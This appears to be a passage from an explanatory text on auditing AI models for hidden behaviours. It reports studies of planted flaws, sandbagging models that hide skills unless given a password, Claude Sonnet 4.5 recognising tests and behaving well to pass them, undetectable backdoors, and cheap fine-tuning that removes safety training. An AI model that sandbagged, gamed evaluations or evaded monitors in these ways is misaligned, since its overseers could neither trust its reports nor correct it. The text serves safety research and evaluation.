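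The averages combine very different results for different training methods. On models that had learned from documents, text completion in bulk succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter training. These models had read thousands of texts about their own behaviour, so it makes sense that plain text completion would reveal some of it. White-box tools helped with these models as well, raising the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% after the milder training.

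Almost nothing worked on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, where the average over all the tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the models trained on documents, several tools would have looked much more useful.

SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with Goodfire's SAE. The list of active features included several on AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Researchers recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery, because the agent had no reason to ask about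 regulation beforehand. But other tools did better on the same model, with the agent succeeding 14 times using activation oracles and 15 times using text completion or prefilling in bulk.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Sampling these messages in bulk succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations.

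The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage to prompting. The bulk tools accepted hints from the agent and returned new material each time. The SAE tool always returned the same list, based on the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 standard prompts, after another model had removed features that seemed meaningless. The agent could not examine features during its own conversations or steer with them. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on the original Llama, so the SAE may lack features for things a model learned later.

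### Why agents waste good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output alone pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test hardly helped the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three reasons for it.

Agents often ignored useful tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk versions of these tools did well because the agent didn't have to make these decisions.

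Some tools also led agents away from methods that would have worked. The agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with the Petri summaries, because it relied on them and asked fewer questions. The summaries did help with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty reduced the agent's success overall, because the steered models reported faults they did not have and the agent spent its time on those.

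The third reason applies most directly to SAEs. For the model that writes code only to satisfy the tests, the SAE's features included one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The link to the behaviour is obvious to someone who already knows about it, but the agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and programming. A person reading a long list of features would also have to make such connections without knowing the behaviour in advance.

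A more capable agent might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, and they expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They also think more work on the tools could raise the scores. Their results are therefore a fair measure of what these tools added for this agent, but not of the most that anyone could learn from a model's internals. The main results come from a single base model, Llama, which had odd habits before the training began. An agent gets no credit for reporting those habits.

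The most important limitation of these studies is that they may overstate how well the tools work. Researchers planted every behaviour through brief training on one subject, and such behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually during ordinary training.

### The traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for this concern in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models that had learned some peculiarity from narrow fine-tuning, such as false beliefs about baking, a love of cats or a tendency to give risky financial advice. They trained the 20 models with false beliefs themselves and took the other 13 from earlier research. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, but Llama 3.3 70B was not among them.

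Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 random web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original. At each of the first five token positions, j, they took the middle-layer activations and averaged the difference:

δ_j = average of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original)

This difference revealed what the training had been about, even though the web texts had nothing to do with cakes or cats. Minder and colleagues converted the difference into the tokens it most resembles, and also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of it. For the model with false beliefs about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". When they steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a scientific method for baking cakes.

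They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The likely cause is overfitting. Every training text was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, predictions of ordinary web text improved, as one would expect if the models had been representing cakes even when the text was unrelated to them.

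For an auditor, this is the strongest white-box result in the field. The method doesn't require an SAE, but it does require the original model or a close relative. In tests on two of the models, comparing against the base version worked about as well as comparing against the chat version. Outsiders who audit a fine-tuned Llama can usually download what they need. AuditBench did not include this method among its 13 sets of tools, so we don't know how well it would have worked on its 56 models.

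But the same result makes success on planted behaviours harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of broad chat training, and traces also became much weaker when the training data covered more varied subjects, as a developer's data normally do. A tool that finds a love of cats in a model trained on nothing else may have detected side effects of the training method. The previous section's results on verbalizers and secret words have the same weakness, because those models were also trained on a single narrow task.

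### When a model hides what it can do

In AuditBench, the evidence was usually somewhere in the model's text, and an agent that tried a wide enough range of prompts could find it. A model sandbags if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Sandbagging is harder to detect from text because the visible result is a wrong answer, and weak models give wrong answers too.

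In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it can. A red team prepared five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that these models had the hidden skill. The others did not sandbag, though the red team gave some of them odd habits to make the task harder. A blue team, which did not know the passwords, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

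In a practice game with simple models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no harmless model. The final game was much harder. In its first phase, the team spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers, called Cedar, and accusing all three harmless models.

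Most of these mistakes came from black-box methods. The team tried many system prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a harmless model. Harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. An AI agent that read the transcripts called a harmless model's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was close to half. The team also suspected a model that was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, because the layers made it look like a larger model and its ordinary mistakes therefore seemed deliberate.

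The probes had pointed to the right answer on Cedar, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. The blue team had trained them on true and false statements by characters that the prompt described as honest or dishonest. Across many tests, the probes' scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the harmless reference model. The scores fell when the researchers later entered the password.

The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, with some reason, since odd but harmless habits also set them off. One harmless model looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. The other sandbagger, Oak, was also a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and it underperformed on just one test, a set of computer security challenges. The probes failed on Oak even after the game, when the researchers knew what to look for.

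Nobody used SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusals, which could be a sign of deliberate failure. But on the same tests, the original Llama's most active feature had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it had refused nothing, so an auditor might easily have accused it of deliberate failure too.

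Another feature, number 17,006, was labelled as the assistant acknowledging that it might be wrong. Its activation increased more from ordinary chats to the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But it was not among the most active features, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. The blue team also would not have had the original model or the password to make these comparisons. Taylor and colleagues could not agree on how much SAEs would have helped.

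The most effective method needed access to the weights but no interpretation of them. In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution and measured the improvement. This restored Cedar's full performance, and the team now identified it with confidence. Fine-tuning would also have raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to build that test and concluded that Oak was harmless. Some harmless models also improved by 10 points or more, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

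A single correct demonstration was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had happened. Removing it may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know whether the model was hiding anything. For open-ended work such as research, a correct demonstration may not exist.

The games included only ten models and one blue team, too few to give reliable detection rates. The red team also directly trained the models to sandbag. A model that chose to underperform without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might keep underperforming even after seeing the demonstration.

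## Why does partial transparency not show that a model is safe?

In the sandbagging games, the blue team ran out of time to test Oak properly and wrongly concluded that it was harmless. Anyone who looks inside a model and finds nothing wrong has the same problem, because a flaw may be somewhere nobody checked.

### The argument step by step

1. A claim that a model is safe covers every input it could receive in the intended use.
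2. A finding about features covers some of the model's activations, on inputs that a researcher chose to run.
3. One harmful mechanism is enough to refute the claim, if the model really uses it.
4. A search that finds no harmful mechanism supports the claim only as far as it would have found one that was there.
5. Nobody knows how likely such a search is to succeed on an ordinary Llama model, and tests with planted flaws suggest that it often fails.

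*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) writes the first step as a formula. If Viol(P, x, s) means that program P breaks a safety rule on input x after s steps, then P is safe if

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

In words, no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. A single violation disproves this, but testing a million inputs without finding one does not prove it. The paper also shows that no computable rule for when to stop testing can solve the problem, because under any such rule, testing ends with "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

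That proof is about programs in general. Llama 3.1 8B is an easier case in principle, because it limits the length of its input and so has a finite number of possible inputs. But its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible 100-token inputs has 511 digits. Nobody can try them all, so researchers hope to learn something from the model's internals that also holds for inputs they haven't tried.

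The third step requires more than a feature with a worrying label. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing them affected the model's output as expected. But the paper warned that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety.

Some invented numbers illustrate the fourth step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users. A team examines 30% of the model's computations and finds nothing, a scenario that comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would have recognised it, the chance that the model contains it falls only to 7.2%:

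(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.072

If the team had examined 99% of the computations, the chance would have fallen to 0.1%.

Real searches are probably less informative than this. Nobody can measure what share of a model's computations they have examined, and explained variance is a poor substitute because a direction that accounts for little variance can still determine the answer. Researchers also choose which features to test instead of sampling them at random. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that picks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. If a feature with a harmless label was responsible for deception, the team would not have tested it.

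### Listing every feature

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a way to close this gap. He wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance on a certain distribution of inputs, which can't show that a model will never do something. A complete list of the model's features might, because the model would have to use those same features on any new input. Researchers could then check the list instead of the inputs. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scaling the analysis to large models.

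To show that a model is safe, a list of its features would have to be complete, and existing lists are far from it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), says that over 30 million features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the list covers at most about 3% of them. Some of the reconstruction error may also remain however wide the dictionary is.

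If Cammarata is right that neurons are the natural units, completeness would be easier to achieve, because a model has a fixed set of neurons and researchers can list them all from the start. They would also have to account for the attention heads.

Each description on the list would have to be right about every input, including unusual ones, but today's automatic labels are based on only a few dozen examples. A billion such labels would be affordable, at about $200,000 based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features.

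Checking how the features work together would be much harder. Any model that can summarise a crime novel has to represent deception, so researchers would need to show that its features for deception never influence what it tells its users. A billion features form about 500,000 trillion pairs, and a harmful behaviour could depend on more than two features. Olah hopes that features belong to families that researchers can study as a group. For example, some neurons seem to follow the pattern "token X in language Y", so one explanation covers many of them.

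The list would also have to describe the original model, not just the SAE or transcoder that imitates part of it. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues point out that the original may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the imitation. They also give an example of how explanations of much smaller networks have changed. In 2023, one team explained how networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

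A reader of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggested a way around the need for completeness: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain a deception circuit. Researchers would then face an engineering problem instead of having to make a claim about the unknown part. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. In a further reply, a commenter warned that a reconstruction can preserve information that nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features. Llama is not ready for this approach, since it predicts text very badly with only five SAEs inserted.

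In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team did not rule out that more time and investment would change this, but it had switched to narrower problems where it could measure progress.

### Rare lies and clean tests

Researchers could give up on listing everything and monitor the model while it works. Suppose they have a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, which is about what the best deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B achieved on the easier tests. Suppose also that one response in 10,000 is a lie. A million responses then contain:

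- 100 lies, of which the detector catches 95
- 999,900 honest responses, of which it flags 9,999

The detector raises about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. Reviewers would have to read through the false alarms and recognise the lies among them, and they would not see the five lies that the detector missed. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more lies through.

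The detector may still be useful, because it reduces the number of responses to review from a million to about 10,000. But reviewers who find one honest response after another may stop paying attention, and they can conclude little from finding no lies among the first 50 alarms.

Testing has a similar limit. Suppose a team draws 3,000 inputs at random from those the model receives in use, and the model handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

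(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

The team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but the rate could be just under that. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 1,000 times in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million tests without a failure.

This calculation applies only to inputs like the ones the team tested. Suppose a model behaves badly when the prompt contains a secret password of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, so 3,000 random guesses would have a one in 70 million chance of including the right one. Someone who knows the password can trigger the behaviour every time.

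Looking at the weights can help with such cases, but not always. Cryptographers have proved that someone who controls the training of certain simple kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard for computers.

### What people run is not always what Meta published

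After people download a Llama model, Meta can't control what they do with it. They write their own system prompts, fine-tune the weights, compress the model to fit smaller hardware and connect it to email accounts or programs that run code. An audit of the published file doesn't automatically cover any of these changes.

Fine-tuning is the best-documented problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes different levels of access to AI, lists several studies showing how easily fine-tuning removes safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about 100 examples for a similar attack, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Zhan and colleagues also removed a closed model's protections through its developer's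 fine-tuning service. A developer can shut down such a service but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A finding about refusal may therefore hold for the file Meta released but not for a copy on someone's server. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accepts that refusal can depend on particular directions or layers in particular model families, but does not treat such findings as proof that a model is safe overall. It also notes that results don't automatically carry over to models that use tools or process images. Tools can make a failure more harmful, since a model with access to an email account can send a misleading sentence to thousands of people instead of one chat user.

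*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, reports a proof by Bakman and colleagues that static black-box tests can't guarantee that a model will still be aligned after an update. One reason is that two models can give the same answers but have different weights, so the same fine-tuning can change them in different ways. An auditor with access to the weights could tell the two models apart, but would still have to predict the effect of future fine-tuning.

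Interpretability can also help people remove safeguards. The same review mentions Ratnakar and Vats, who found a steerable "safety axis" for refusal that both attackers and defenders can use. Barez and colleagues add that someone who knows which circuit produces refusals could write requests that don't activate it. They see this as a reason to publish some details carefully, but not to keep interpretability research secret, since outside researchers can find failures that a developer has missed.

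*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open-weight models for the worst misuse they could allow, including after deliberate retraining. An evaluator would fine-tune the model as an attacker might, then test the result. This gives better evidence than an audit of the original model alone, but it covers only the kinds of fine-tuning the evaluator tried.

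Open weights let a company audit the exact version of Llama it runs, whereas customers of a closed model usually can't look inside it. But interpretability tools may no longer work after the company modifies the model. The NLA for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, became much less accurate on fine-tuned versions.

### What a safety case would need

In many situations, a developer can argue that a model is safe enough for a particular use without proving that it will never lie. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Such an argument has to cover only the inputs that occur in that context, rather than every possible input, and it can allow a level of risk that people are willing to accept.

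*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts safety cases by their claims, arguments and evidence. A claim may hold only under certain constraints, such as limits on the tools a model can use. An argument may rest on the model's inability to cause a certain harm or on a comparison with another system. Evidence can come from tests, mathematical proofs, risk calculations or explanations of how the model works. The paper calls this last type mechanistic evidence and cites only a handful of core references for it, compared with more than two dozen for tests and other empirical evidence.

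If a safety case for an open-weight model relies on the model's refusals, $200 of fine-tuning may be enough to invalidate it. An argument that the model lacks dangerous knowledge is harder to undermine, because an attacker would have to teach the model something the attacker may not know. But interpretability is poorly suited to showing that knowledge is missing, since a model may have a concept even if researchers find no feature for it.

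Suppose a company wants to use Llama 3.3 70B to summarise customer complaints. It claims that fewer than one summary in 100,000 deliberately hides a serious complaint. To support this with tests alone, it would need about 300,000 random summaries without a failure. If it wants to rely partly on a deception probe, the safety case should include:

- The exact model file, system prompt, tools and type of text, along with a list of changes that would require new tests.
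- The share of hidden complaints that the probe misses. The company could measure this on models that it has trained in several ways to hide complaints, including some that other tools failed to catch.
- The number of false alarms on real complaints, and enough staff to review them.
- Evidence that the probe reads something the model uses, and that the model can't hide complaints in another way.
- A method for noticing when the probe stops working.

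The last two requirements are easy to overlook. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deceptive circuit has been removed when a backup pathway has taken over its function. They also warn that these tools can fail silently, because a steering vector that no longer works doesn't produce an error message. The company could occasionally insert summaries it knows are deceptive and check that the probe flags them.

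Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state which tool they used and how much of the model they analyzed. A researcher who examined only the 10% of connections with the highest attribution scores should write that she found no deceptive circuit among those connections, not that the model has none. Readers could then judge how likely the search was to find such a circuit if the model had one.

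Even with a carefully written safety case, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before they release a model. For an open-weight model, the decision falls largely to whoever runs it, since only that person knows the final prompt, tools and use.

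Interpretability can already do the narrower job of finding mistakes in the rest of a safety case. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The steering only partly solved the problem, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, but 0% was clearly too low. The model is closed, and outsiders would have to repeat this kind of test on Llama to know whether it works there.

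### What researchers expect from interpretability

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about scans that work even on very advanced models, and bet that they would take five to ten years. He worried that powerful AI might arrive sooner, and thought it too early for governments to mandate scans because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

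A scan that detects most of a model's problems would be very useful, but it would not show that the model has none. If it had a 90% chance of detecting each of ten independent problems, it would miss at least one about 65% of the time. Amodei doesn't present the scan as sufficient by itself. He compares it to an MRI that a doctor might use to diagnose a disease, and then use again after prescribing a drug.

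Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps even the only one. The argument is that a deceptive model can output whatever people want to hear, but its internal activity would be much harder to fake. Nanda now thinks people who make this argument apply a double standard, because they recognise the serious flaws of tests that use only a model's outputs but assume that interpretability has no equally serious ones. One of his main objections is that it is hard to prove a negative. When researchers find no deceptive circuit, he asks how they know they didn't miss one, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

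Nanda doubts that either approach will become highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems worked on interpretability. He still wants interpretability to be one of several methods, and in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he singled out probes as a simple technique that works.

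*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues for expecting more. Ho says that models contain orderly structure that existing tools can already find. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers as helices. Researchers can also record every part of a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, whereas biologists work with imperfect measurements. Some methods improve with more computing power, and language models can take over much of the tedious work. Finally, the field is small, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Ho's guess.

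The argument about access applies directly to Llama, but researchers who can record every activation still have to work out which inputs to run. The examples of orderly structure show that some of a model's behaviour has a simple explanation, but not how much. Addition in Llama has already turned out to be more complicated than the first account of the helices suggested. Ho, whose company sells interpretability, accepts that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

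The optimists and sceptics agree on more than their titles suggest. Nanda and Goodfire's Tom McGrath both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long list of unsolved problems in the field. Neither Amodei nor Ho claims that today's tools can show that a model is safe. They disagree with Nanda mainly about how complete the tools can become, and whether this will happen before AI systems are too powerful for mistakes to be acceptable.

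The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes no side in that dispute, but it warns that failing to identify a risk in testing doesn't mean that the risk is low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources. The same warning applies to interpretability. The report recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can stop what another lets through.

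### Would several imperfect methods be enough?

The strongest reply to the argument so far is defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect methods so that no single one has to cover everything. A developer could combine tests, probes, human review and limits on what a model is allowed to do, much as people combine vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious diseases.

Adding a second detector can remove most of the false alarms if the two fail independently. In the earlier example, suppose the second detector is as good as the first and checks only the responses that the first one flagged. It would leave about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, up from less than 1%. But if role-play, for example, sets off both detectors, many of the false alarms would remain.

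The same applies to missed flaws. If three methods each miss a flaw 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Now suppose that half of each method's failures have a common cause. In 10% of cases, something about the model defeats all three methods at once. In the other 90%, each method independently misses the flaw 11.1% of the time, so it still misses 20% overall. All three now fail together in about 10.1% of cases:

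0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

The risk is almost 13 times as high, although each method works exactly as well as before. A developer who measured each method separately would not notice the increase.

Some evidence suggests that looking inside a model adds independent information. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed because the model recognised them, and the steering experiment worked by targeting that recognition. In the sandbagging games, probes pointed to Cedar while tests based on prompts misled the blue team. Nanda sees interpretability as a potential source of "de-correlated signal". One commenter on his post suggested that this might matter more outside the laboratory, because companies work hard to make a chatbot's answers sound friendly, which may make them less informative than its activations.

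Other evidence suggests that different tools can fail for the same reasons. In AuditBench, the models that were hardest to audit had learned not to confess in words, and tools that read their activations also did badly on them. Two probes trained on the same artificial lies are likely to miss the same unfamiliar kinds of lie, even if they read different layers.

Automation can add another common cause of failure. If the same language model labels the features, writes the test prompts and judges the answers, one blind spot can affect all three. Olah raised the related concern that an AI system that audits other AI systems might itself be untrustworthy, and that many ways of dealing with this would make the failures of interpretability more like those of other safety methods. He compared the situation to the four-colour theorem, which has a computer proof that people can't follow in full.

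Developers can also make the methods fail together by training on their results. If a detector finds a "bad thought" and training penalises it, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raised this objection after Goodfire announced that it wanted to use interpretability to guide training. Goodfire takes a different approach, splitting the training signal into meaningful parts and choosing which to apply, but the post leaves open whether this avoids the problem. Until somebody tests this, a developer who uses a tool in training should not count the same tool as an independent check afterwards.

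Attackers also make the layers' failures dependent, because they look for an input that gets past every layer at once. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7% chance, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attackers might do better by learning from their failures.

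For open-weight models, a single decision can remove most of the layers of protection. Someone who runs Llama on her own computer can leave out the monitoring, replace the system prompt and fine-tune away the refusals, and Meta can't close her account. This matters less for accidents, because a company that wants its system to be safe has no reason to turn off its own protections. Against deliberate misuse, protections outside the model are more independent of the user's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, which remain in place whatever someone does to the weights.
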